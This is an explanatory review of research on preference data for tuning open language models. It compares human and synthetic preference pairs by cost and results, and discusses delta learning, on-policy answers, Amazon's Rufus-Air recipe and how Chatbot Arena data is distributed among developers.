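A developer who buys preference pairs must also choose whether to get them from people or from models. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources at equal cost by training the base versions of Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on helpfulness and summarization.

Each model first went through SFT on the chosen answers, then through DPO on the full pairs. Both stages therefore used the same data, so there was no budget to split between them. This is convenient, but it means reusing prompts, which Raghavendra and colleagues had found harmful.

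The SFT version of Tülu 3 8B generated the synthetic pairs by playing both the user and the assistant and writing two versions of the final answer. Qwen3-32B then judged each pair 32 times, and the majority decided the label. A helpfulness pair cost $0.0102 and a summarization pair $0.0194. For helpfulness, judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 total. A single vote matched the majority about 92% of the time, so one vote per pair would have cut the price to about $0.0005 while changing roughly one label in 12.

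Banerjee and colleagues assumed a price of $1.30 per human pair, which they took from an Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. At the assumed prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. The team tested both kinds at budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tested human data at $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs. A model judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts per task.

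Most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then levelled off. At $1,000, Olmo 3's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers think data quality limited the gains, since a single 8B model generated all of the data.

Human data from HelpSteer3 had little effect on helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The team tested no HelpSteer3 budget between those amounts, so human data may have matched the best synthetic result at a budget well below $13,000.

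In summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic pairs and 59% with human ones. Qwen's win rate was 41% without any training and fell to 20% with 230 human pairs. It took about 6,000 human pairs, which cost $7,800, to return to the starting level, and 12,000 pairs raised the win rate to only 53%.

The tests may have favoured the synthetic data. The generator's prompt included a sample conversation from Anthropic's helpfulness data as a guide to length and format, and the helpfulness test came from the same source. HelpSteer3's examples are nearly six times as long on average. But Anthropic's own human pairs, which match the test even better, did worse than HelpSteer3, so a close match can't be the whole explanation. For summaries, the judge's instructions put format and brevity first. Models trained on human pairs may have lost many comparisons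 because they wrote 213 tokens on average, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic pairs. People also find such comparisons hard. Two of the researchers judged the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on only 60%.

Mixing human and synthetic pairs nearly always did worse than using the better source alone. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that spending 90% of the money on human pairs still gives about 14 synthetic pairs for each human one, so the team spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs. At 99%, the helpfulness mixture contained 9,900 human pairs and about 12,700 synthetic ones. Llama's summarization win rate was between 52% and 56% with a mixture, below even the 59% it reached with human pairs alone, so the synthetic pairs apparently did some harm. The researchers pooled both sources in the same run. They suggest next testing whether adding a small number of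 human pairs chosen for a specific weakness works better.

The choice of human dataset also mattered. Models trained on Stanford SHP, which takes its labels from Reddit votes, performed worse than the base models they started from in all three families, so a developer would have done better not to buy labels of this quality. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post and clear differences in score did not solve the problem. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Reddit users upvote comments for being funny or visible as well as helpful, and that forum comments are a poor model for an assistant's answers.

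### What the prices leave out

The accuracy of the dollar comparison depends on the price assumed for a human-annotated pair. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but other estimates vary far more. Liu and colleagues estimated that pairs for Skywork-Reward-V2 cost $0.10 to $0.70 each, with fewer than 20 trained annotators spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. Lambert estimates that laboratories pay $5 to $20 per pair.

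| Who judges | Price per pair | Cost of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 32 votes per pair | $0.0102 | $102 |
| Skywork's small trained team | $0.10–0.70 | $1,000–7,000 |
| Google Cloud's annotation service | $0.67 | $6,700 |
| Crowdworkers, as Banerjee and colleagues assume | $1.30 | $13,000 |
| Annotators at Lambert's prices | $5–20 | $50,000–200,000 |

At the lowest of these prices for human data, the 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs that beat synthetic data on two of the three models would cost $1,000, the same as the largest synthetic budget. At the highest, they would cost $200,000. At either price, synthetic data would reach a good result with less money, since it needed only a few hundred dollars. Whether the better result from human data is worth paying for depends almost entirely on the price a developer can get.

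The price of a synthetic pair covers only running the two models that made the data, not training them. Someone else had already paid for Tülu 3's instruction data and for all of Qwen3's training, including whatever human judgements went into it. An open developer can download both models for free and reasonably ignore that cost, but the low price depends on other developers continuing to release models good enough to write and judge the answers.

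## Whether preference data must come from humans or from the model being trained

Human preference data is scarce, but cheap synthetic pairs mostly train a general assistant just as well. The best public synthetic sets have usually beaten the best public human ones. Pairs written by other models also work well, even though there are good reasons to prefer on-policy data, which comes from the model being trained. The case for human judgement is stronger in specialist fields and less common languages, but hardly anyone has tested it there under fair conditions.

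### How models make preference pairs

UltraFeedback set the pattern for synthetic preference data. It gave each of about 64,000 prompts to four models from a pool of 17, which ranged from weak early chatbots to GPT-4. GPT-4 then rated every answer on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave it an overall score.

Hugging Face turned these scores into pairs for *Zephyr* (2023) by taking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. If the four scores are 4.8, 4.5, 3.3 and 1.8, always rejecting the worst answer would pair 4.8 with 1.8, an easy contrast. Random choice can also pair 4.8 with 4.5, so the model has to learn finer distinctions.

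Hugging Face started from Mistral 7B, ran SFT on conversations generated by ChatGPT, and then ran DPO on these pairs. The resulting model, Zephyr, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, while Meta's 70B Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with over a million human comparisons, scored 6.86. The comparison favors Zephyr because GPT-4 both labelled its training data and judged the test. Still, a small team built a competitive chat model without buying any human comparisons.

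### What matters most in preference tuning

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed one part of preference tuning at a time. They started from the 13B Tülu 2 SFT model, which averaged 56.8 across six categories of tests.

| What they changed | Comparison | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Worst and best of 14 sets, with DPO | 51.5 and 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO and PPO on the best set | 61.0 and 62.2 |
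| Reward model | 13B and 70B, with PPO on the best set | 62.2 and 62.8 |
| Prompts used during PPO | General prompts and prompts aimed at one skill | Little or no difference |

The choice of data had by far the largest effect. The best dataset raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, but no dataset changed factual knowledge much. Other factors had smaller effects overall but helped more with particular skills. The 70B reward model raised GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%, and mathematics prompts improved performance in mathematics.

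The best dataset was UltraFeedback, using the average of GPT-4's scores for separate qualities. Using the overall scores instead gave 60.3. The best human-annotated datasets were Anthropic's HH, at 58.1, and the original HelpSteer, at 58.0, although HH has about 17 times as many pairs as HelpSteer.

This ranking is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges better than people, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. AlpacaFarm allows a fairer comparison because it has one set of human preferences and one of GPT-4 preferences. Training on the human set gave an average of 56.2, and training on the GPT-4 set, which had twice as many pairs, gave 56.9. On this evidence, human and GPT-4 preferences are about equally useful.

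Human preference data can also make a model less safe. Training on votes from Chatbot Arena lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Votes from anonymous visitors are weak evidence about comparisons by trained specialists, and vice versa, though both are called "human preference data".

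### The argument for on-policy pairs

Suppose an assistant often ignores the last part of a long request but rarely invents facts, while the older models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers have the opposite problem. Many UltraFeedback pairs will then train the assistant not to invent facts, which it seldom does anyway, and few will train it to follow the whole request. If the assistant writes the answers itself, some will ignore the end of the request, and a judge can mark those down.

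This is a good argument, but it assumes that a model learns only about the exact text in a pair. DPO changes parameters that the model uses for all its answers, so what it learns from another model's text can carry over to its own. In the experiment with bold headings, for example, training on fixed pairs changed how the model answered new prompts.

PPO trains on fresh answers from the current model, so comparing it with DPO gives some indirect evidence of whether such answers help. With the same labelled pairs, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across five datasets. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Some of the difference may come from the algorithm rather than the fresh answers.

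Ai2 tested the source of the answers more directly for Tülu 3 and found that adding answers from its own SFT model to those from other models worked better than using only the other models' answers.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, took this further with the same 8B SFT model. They collected four of its own answers to each prompt and four from other models, had a judge model score them from 0 to 9, and formed pairs with matching score gaps. Pairs with one answer from each source gave the best results, beating pairs written entirely by other models by 1.4 points and pairs written entirely by the trained model by 2.6. Purely on-policy data did worst, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the on-policy argument.

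In another test, He and colleagues kept one answer from each source but fixed which source supplied the chosen answer. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks, on which the SFT model had averaged 16.9.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Either source | The other source | 29.4 |
| The trained model | Another model | 23.4 |
| Another model | The trained model | 15.9 |

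As the last row shows, pairing good answers from a strong model with the student's own rejected attempts left the student slightly worse than before, though the method seems sensible. He and colleagues suspect that the student learns a shortcut. If its own answer is always the rejected one, it can lower the DPO loss by avoiding whatever is typical of its writing, including the good parts. This shortcut no longer works when each source is sometimes preferred.

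The match between models seems to matter for reward models too. Ai2 also tested reward models in PPO training for RewardBench 2 (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench. Reward models with high benchmark scores could give poor results if they came from a different base model than the model being trained. Ivison and colleagues had seen a similar gap between benchmark scores and training results. Broader training data raised their 13B reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the model trained with it did slightly worse (61.6 against 62.2).

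An open developer should therefore include some of the model's own answers if possible. Leaving them out seems to lower scores by a point or two, much less than the difference between a good and a bad preference dataset.

### Delta learning

If preference pairs from other models work, those models might not need to be good. The delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues is that two weak answers can improve a stronger model if one is reliably better than the other. The hypothesis requires the chosen answers to be no better than what the model can already produce, so that SFT on them hurts or at best does nothing. It also requires preference tuning on the pairs to raise the model above the level of the chosen answers.

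The clearest example uses answers from two weaker models to train Tülu 3's 8B SFT model. The 8B model scores 76.0% on GSM8K, compared with 75.7% for Llama 3.2 3B and 44.4% for Llama 3.2 1B. Geng and colleagues report that SFT on one weaker model's answers lowered the 8B model's score to 70.3%, and SFT on the other's lowered it to 46.4%. The lower figure is presumably for the 1B model's answers, since it is close to that model's own score. DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen and the 1B model's as rejected raised the 8B model's score to 81.5%, above either weaker model's score.

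The 3B model more often reaches the right answer, writes out its steps or gives enough detail, and DPO teaches the student those differences.

Geng and colleagues ran a control to test whether any DPO run would have helped. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of its 3B sibling, so no chosen answer was better than the model could already produce. The model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain of 0.4 points is small enough to be noise, but the results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts.

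### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler kind of model, which sorts points in a high-dimensional space into two classes. Each model classifies the points according to a direction, and the closer this is to the direction of the true rule, the more accurate the model is. The student is trained to prefer the labels of a better teacher, with direction $\theta_c$, over those of a worse teacher, with direction $\theta_r$. On average, each update moves the student along $\theta_c - \theta_r$ (with both scaled to the same length).

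Write $\alpha$ for the cosine of the angle between a model's direction and the true one. The student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

where $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student and $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The first term is the useful signal. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is about 0.10. It is positive although both teachers are worse than the student.

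In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so $N$ is usually near zero. In this example, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions. The signal shrinks as the student improves, and the first term is about 14 times smaller for a student that is 95% accurate.

Real language models don't make random errors, because most of them learned from similar web pages. A mistake that both teachers make equally often cancels out of the difference and does no harm, but one that the better teacher makes more often than the worse one does cause harm.

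One such fault involves safety. Qwen 2.5 3B is better overall than the 1.5B version but easier to trick into answering harmful requests, scoring 57.6 against 71.1 on resistance to such tricks. DPO on pairs that marked the 3B model's responses as preferred cut the Tülu student's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. The size difference can't be the only cause, because Tülu 3's own preference data also lowered resistance, to 79.1, on the same prompts. But a developer who assumes that the bigger model is better in every way will sometimes train the student toward worse behavior.

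### Replacing Tülu 3's preference data

Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data to test whether weak pairs could support a full recipe. Ai2 had generated the original answers with 22 models and spent about $10,000 on ratings from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues used two small models from the same family and always preferred the larger model's answer, so they needed no judge. When the larger model was the 3B one, generating the answers took about 6% as much computing as generating the original ones. The table gives the average over 11 benchmarks and the scores on MATH and AlpacaEval 2.

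| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 57.2 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 39.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Many models | 63.0 | 42.6 | 32.8 |

The best weak pairs matched the original data. Data from the same two Qwen models also matched Ai2's preference data for OLMo 2 7B, averaging 55.0 against 54.8.

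Qwen 2.5 3B is about as good as the student on average, however, and its MATH score of 63.1 is twice the student's, so the mathematics gains in that row could come partly from ordinary learning from a better teacher. The first pair of Qwen models is better evidence that weaker models can improve the student's overall average, since the chosen model is 11.4 points worse than the student and DPO still added 2.1 points.

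Model size was a decent substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the larger-is-better rule on 80.5% of the pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead, the student's average fell slightly, from 63.4 to 62.9, and its answers were about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o's labels favor longer answers. The size rule avoids that bias because its labels don't depend on the answers themselves.

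### How good and how different the answers should be

Geng and colleagues paired all seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 with one another, which gave 21 datasets, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew, but gaps above about 0.55 points brought no further gain. The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, but mainly up to the student's own level.

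Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. Both took their chosen answers from the 72B model and their rejected ones from the 14B or 32B model. During training, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, which DPO allows as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. When both answers are much better than anything the student writes, this may teach it to avoid good behaviour. So buying better chosen answers can waste money or even harm the student if the rejected ones improve as well.

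AIR (He et al.) seems to contradict delta learning. It found that pairs with high-scoring chosen answers (8 or 9) beat those with low-scoring ones (6 or below) by 9.4 points, even when the score gaps between chosen and rejected answers were similar. It also found that moderate gaps (2 or 3) beat larger ones (4 or more) by 5.4 points.

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Delta learning also works less well when the chosen answers are far below the student's level, and answers scoring 6 or less may often be that weak. The studies also formed their pairs differently. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts whichever models wrote the answers, while He and colleagues selected pairs by score. If even the best answer to a prompt scores only 5, the prompt may be confusing or too hard, and the low result may reflect the prompt more than the answers.

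Choices like these add up. With 14,000 pairs each time, He and colleagues improved an ordinary preference dataset step by step.

| Change | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 | |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Moderate gaps in score | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Higher-scoring answers | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| One answer from the trained model in each pair | 44.61 | 0.65 |
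| Prompts on which models' scores vary little | 45.68 | 1.07 |

The total gain is 5.31 points, nearly as much as the 6.34 that the ordinary data had added to the SFT model. But about 85% of it comes from MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard, where a model judges the answers. The recipe did less to improve correctness, with gains of 1.6 and 2.3 points on the two sets of tests with mostly checkable answers.

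Simplifying the judge's task produced the largest single improvement. Asking Llama 3.1 70B to score one answer, with no guidelines, worked better than asking it to compare two answers or follow a detailed checklist. It also worked better than using a specialised reward model that scored ten points higher on RewardBench. An open developer can improve synthetic labels more by writing a better prompt for the judge than by changing the source of the answers.

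Djuhera and colleagues' *When Data Is the Algorithm* compares five public preference datasets on two SFT models, both trained on Tülu 3's instruction data. The table shows how much DPO on each dataset added to the average score on 14 tests.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | +3.9 | +3.0 |
| ORPO (a general mixture that shares the method's name) | +2.0 | +2.0 |
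| UltraFeedback | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| HelpSteer | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.1 | +1.6 |

HelpSteer, the human-labelled set, did poorly, but again this may not be because humans labelled it. It is small, a reward model rated many of its paired answers as nearly equal, and a language model rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse. The code pairs raised Llama's HumanEval score by almost 13 points but lowered its scores on several reasoning tests, so a specialised set can be very good for its own task and still show little benefit on average. Djuhera and colleagues then selected the best pairs from all five sets to make UltraMix, which was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's mixture and did better on key benchmarks.

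### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers applied delta learning by pairing answers from a large Qwen3 model with answers from a small one. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the 7B Think model's preference data contained about 200,000 such pairs.

Olmo 3 provides good evidence that a large and reliable gap between chosen and rejected answers helps. SFT on the chosen answers made the Think model worse, while DPO on the full pairs made it better. But Olmo 3 doesn't test whether weak answers are enough, because the 32B model is a strong teacher for a 7B student.

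In their slides on this work, *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe how the method also changed Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs. The team deliberately added weak models to the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Ordinary pipelines had been filling their pools with increasingly strong models, which can shrink the gap between chosen and rejected answers that DPO learns from. They add that Hugging Face arrived at a similar setup for SmolLM3.

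The slides also list problems that the earlier research had not covered. Some trained models said their name was ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Others did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use, which Geng and Lambert attribute to length bias. An SFT model that started out worse than another could end up much better after DPO, as Apple had also found. None of these problems would show up in a comparison of preference datasets on one fixed SFT model.

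### The case for human judgement

A model trained on synthetic preference labels picks up the biases of the model that produced them, such as a bias toward long answers. Tests scored by a similar model can't reveal these biases, and most of the evidence for synthetic data comes at least partly from such tests.

Human annotators also disagree with one another, so the standard a judge model has to meet is lower than it might seem. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors. The figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that GPT-4 is only somewhat worse than another annotator at predicting what a person will prefer. The more serious worry is that a judge model repeats the same quirk in every label, which pushes its errors in the same direction. With 100 annotators who have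 different tastes, many of these quirks cancel out in a large dataset.

Human judges should add the most where the judge model lacks the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, a doctor may notice that a fluent answer recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, and a native Korean speaker may notice that a grammatically correct sentence is rude. The larger-is-better rule can't help much with faults that large and small models share, because DPO learns from the differences between the two answers.

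HelpSteer3, with its specialist and multilingual annotators, is the best openly available source of such judgements. Reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on it picked the better answer 82.4% of the time on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, roughly ten points above the best earlier results for reward models. Many questions in these benchmarks have right and wrong answers, so style alone doesn't explain the gain.

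This is the strongest published result for open human preference data. Nvidia did not train the same reward model on the same pairs with synthetic labels, so the result does not show that people labelled the pairs better than a model could have. A strong starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, also contributed. In the dollar-matched experiments, HelpSteer3's human pairs beat the best synthetic pairs on two of three models, but only when far more money was spent on the human pairs.

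### Testing the judge and the answers separately

Most comparisons so far have changed the judge, the answers and the prompts at once. A better experiment would use one SFT model and one set of prompts to collect two groups of answer pairs, one that includes the model's own answers and one written entirely by other models. The average gap in quality between the two answers in a pair should be the same in both groups, since Geng and colleagues found that this gap alone can account for much of the result. Trained annotators and a judge model would each label every pair, giving four datasets.

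With 10,000 pairs in each group, the human labels would cost between $100,000 and $400,000 at Lambert's prices. If the two judges agreed on 65% of the pairs, only 3,500 in each group would have different labels. The whole difference between human and synthetic judgement would come from those pairs, so a smaller study could easily miss it.

The prompts should include ordinary chat, a specialist field such as medicine, and a language in which the judge model is weak. People who labelled none of the training data should compare the finished models without knowing which is which. If human labels give better results only outside ordinary chat, open developers could use a judge model for ordinary chat and spend their small annotation budgets on specialists.

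## How far open models get with the data they have

With public data alone, a developer can now get better results from an open base model than its original developer did a year earlier. Amazon did this in September 2026 with Rufus-Air, which used no new human annotation. It outscores the official assistant built on the same base model on 19 of 20 benchmarks. The exception is creative writing, where one might expect human preferences to matter most. These results are weaker evidence than they appear that the shortage of preference data lowers the quality of open models' prose and has little other effect.

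### How Amazon built Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model has 106 billion parameters but uses 12 billion for each token.

All 9.01 million SFT examples came from 17 public datasets, and Amazon kept the existing answers instead of generating new ones. About 27 billion tokens counted toward the loss. Mathematics and long software-engineering sessions supplied 19% of the examples but 49% of those tokens, while general chat supplied 12%. Amazon trained for three passes through the data, which took 512 GPUs about 13 days. Test scores stopped improving during the first pass, so Amazon continued from a checkpoint partway through the second.

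That checkpoint already beat Z.ai's finished assistant, which had been through reinforcement learning, at following precise instructions and on both years of AIME, but it trailed by 5.7 points on GPQA.

Seven reinforcement learning stages followed. The first three covered reasoning, programming and instruction following, the next three taught the model to use tools, repair software and search the web, and the last was RLHF. Amazon generally put the most reliable rewards first, because a model has less time to exploit an unreliable reward that is introduced late.

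The instruction stage shows how synthetic data can replace some human judgement. One model played a user who revised earlier requests and added distractions, while other models took turns as the assistant. Each of the 13,000 conversations had a short list of requirements for the final answer, such as avoiding shellfish because the user had mentioned an allergy. A program checked the requirements it could, and a model judged the rest. Training on these conversations and 14,000 single-turn prompts raised the score on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, from 31.1 to 55.8.

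Amazon ran the finished Rufus-Air and three other models through its own tests. Of those three, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 has the same base model as Rufus-Air, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super has a different base model of similar size.

| Test | What it covers | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air (official) | INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Precise instructions | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 | 68.6 |
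| Multi-challenge | Long conversations | 65.8 | 36.0 | 36.5 | 50.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 88.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 89.1 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 86.7 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 76.4 | 59.6 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 65.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 | 59.2 |
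| Tau2-Telecom | Customer service with tools | 93.0 | 32.7 | 40.8 | 72.4 |
| BrowseComp | Web research | 37.1 | 22.7 | 12.3 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Judged answers | 89.1 | 55.0 | 54.6 | 74.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | Judged answers | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 | 61.5 |

The lead over the official release is 43 points on IFBench but only 0.2 points on AIME 2026, a 30-problem test where each problem is worth about 3.3 points.

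### RLHF with public prompts and a public reward model

Amazon's last stage used no human labels directly. It used 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's HH data without the accompanying answers and preferences. The model wrote five new answers to each prompt, and an open reward model, the 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scored them. GRPO then made the higher-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for excessive length.

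This raised Arena-Hard v2 scores from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged each answer by comparing it with one from an early version of GPT-4. Scores on the other benchmarks Amazon monitored during the run moved by at most 1.3 points.

Amazon's recipe used no new human annotation, but human preferences still had some influence because Skywork's annotators had checked some of the pairs used to train the reward model.

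HelpSteer3 has more varied and demanding prompts than HH, but when Amazon trained on them, the reward rose slowly and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which could not reliably score answers to such prompts. They also left out prompts with complex instructions or tool use for the same reason.

Amazon had plenty of prompts but lacked a reward model good enough to judge answers to the harder ones. The shortage of expert preference data may well matter, since a better reward model would probably need reliable comparisons of answers to difficult prompts. Experts or a stronger model might supply those comparisons, but Amazon tested neither.

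### Why Rufus-Air beat the official release

The official release is about a year older than Rufus-Air. Z.ai described it in August 2025, while papers on at least seven of the 17 datasets that Amazon used appeared in 2026. Some of the answers in Amazon's data came from models released too late for Z.ai to train on their output, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison is therefore between public data from 2026 and whatever data Z.ai had in 2025. Public data from 2025 might have done much worse.

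INTELLECT-3 gives some support to this explanation. Prime Intellect's technical report on the model dates from December 2025, about nine months before Rufus-Air. INTELLECT-3 scored close to the official release on most tests in the table, but well below Rufus-Air on nearly all of them. The base model was the same, so the difference came from the later data or training, but two recipes are too few to tell which.

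Amazon also had an advantage in some of the tests. It tested tool use, except for web research, in the same software environment it had used for training. It also trained on large numbers of instructions with checkable constraints, and IFBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows such instructions. One of its SFT datasets, AReaL-tau2-data, is named after the Tau2 family of tests. Amazon screened its data for copied test questions and found few, but a model can benefit from practice on similar tasks without having seen the questions.

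These objections weaken the 43-point and 60-point leads as evidence about public data. They matter less for the narrower claim that a developer can match a company's official assistant without buying preference data, because Rufus-Air would still match the official assistant on mathematics and science if the most favourable tests were left out.

### What the creative-writing score shows

In creative writing, Rufus-Air trailed the official release by 21.7 points before RLHF and by 7.3 points after it, so RLHF with a public reward model closed about two thirds of the gap. Better human preference data might close the rest, but the remaining gap has several other possible explanations.

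General chat made up a small part of the SFT tokens, and the model went through six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, instructions and tools before it was first trained on open-ended quality. The RLHF prompts came from short conversations with an assistant, and Amazon prioritized concise, helpful and harmless answers over good stories. Amazon has not tried a reward model trained for style. The length penalty may also have lowered the model's score, if the judge preferred longer stories.

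INTELLECT-3 scored even lower in creative writing, at 45.4. This could mean that outside developers lack something Z.ai has, but it could equally mean that both cared more about reasoning and tools. The comparison also doesn't show how much human preference data went into the official release.

On hard prompts, however, where Claude was also the judge, Rufus-Air led the official release by 28 points even before RLHF. This lead would be surprising if a lack of human preferences hurt open-ended answers in general, although answering hard prompts probably depends more on problem-solving than writing stories does.

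A direct test would be to repeat only the last stage with a reward model trained on people's judgements of stories, then ask other people to compare the results. Until someone does this, the gap in creative writing is only weak evidence that human preferences matter there.

### The prediction that an open GPT-4 would fall short

In *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's* (January 2024), Lambert predicted that an open model would soon equal GPT-4's benchmark scores without being as useful. His main reason was that open developers were far behind in RLHF and other preference tuning. He considered DPO only a starting point and wanted more work on data and evaluation. Most open fine-tuning data came from GPT-4 or similar models, and he cited a talk by OpenAI's John Schulman on how such distilled data can limit a model.

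He thought Meta could have done most to close the gap by releasing the code and preference data behind Llama 2. Outsiders could then have tested whether preference tuning needed reinforcement learning and whether off-policy data worked. He hoped 2024 would be the last year in which open developers were "in the dark" about preference data.

He also pointed out that ChatGPT is a product that includes other systems besides the model, such as one that screens the model's answers, so a downloadable model could match GPT-4 and still be less useful than ChatGPT.

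Lambert reviewed the prediction later in 2024, after Meta had released Llama 3.1. He wrote in Interconnects that he had been right that open developers wouldn't get the data, but wrong that they wouldn't get the model.

SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* dates the catch-up later. It finds that Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap only to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On its composite measure, an open model first matched GPT-4o in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5.

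In either account, the model that caught up was an open-weight model from a company with its own private training data. Llama 3.1 is therefore poor evidence that preference data doesn't matter, since Meta had bought a great deal of it and released the resulting model. That model may be enough for someone who only wants to use a good open model, but Lambert's original worry still holds for someone who wants to learn how to make one or to change what it learned from those preferences.

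Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" with closed ones, but warns that a single number for the gap doesn't show which abilities differ. The gap can't be attributed to preference data alone, because closed laboratories also differ from open developers in computing power, staff and pretraining.

### Synthetic and human preferences at Nvidia

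Nvidia has tried both human and synthetic preference data. For Nemotron-4 340B, its large open-weight model of 2024, it used a lot of synthetic data instead of the human preferences that Meta was buying. Interconnects reported that people mostly did not consider the result comparably strong.

That judgement is about the model's reputation and doesn't rest on a controlled comparison. Nvidia and Meta had different base models, and Nvidia had to rely on the judge models of the time. The later experiments with matched synthetic and human pairs are better evidence about synthetic preference data, and their results are considerably more favourable to it.

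Nvidia has since continued to pay for human judgements, which its Nemotron team released as HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. It also publishes synthetic instruction data, including two of the datasets in Rufus-Air's SFT mix. One of these contains solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and critiques from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Nvidia now combines human preferences with answers from other companies' models, and outsiders can download some of both.

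Nemotron 3 Super had the best creative-writing score of the four models that Amazon tested. Its lead over the official GLM release is only 1.2 points, and it has a different base model, so Nvidia's annotators may not explain the difference. Lambert notes that the exact balance between human and machine preferences in the latest models is unknown.

### Who gets Chatbot Arena's data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the feedback volunteers provide for free on Chatbot Arena went to companies with closed models. The paper estimated each developer's share from how often its models appeared in the site's comparisons.

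| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All developers of closed models, including these two | 61.4% |
| Developers of 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| Developers of 41 fully open models | 8.9% |

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of four academic and non-profit institutions: Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley (a little over 0.9%).

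Several of the site's practices contributed to this. On some days, one OpenAI or Google model appeared in 34% of all comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for an Ai2 model. Some companies also tested many unreleased versions at once. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The site removed open models from its comparisons more often than closed ones.

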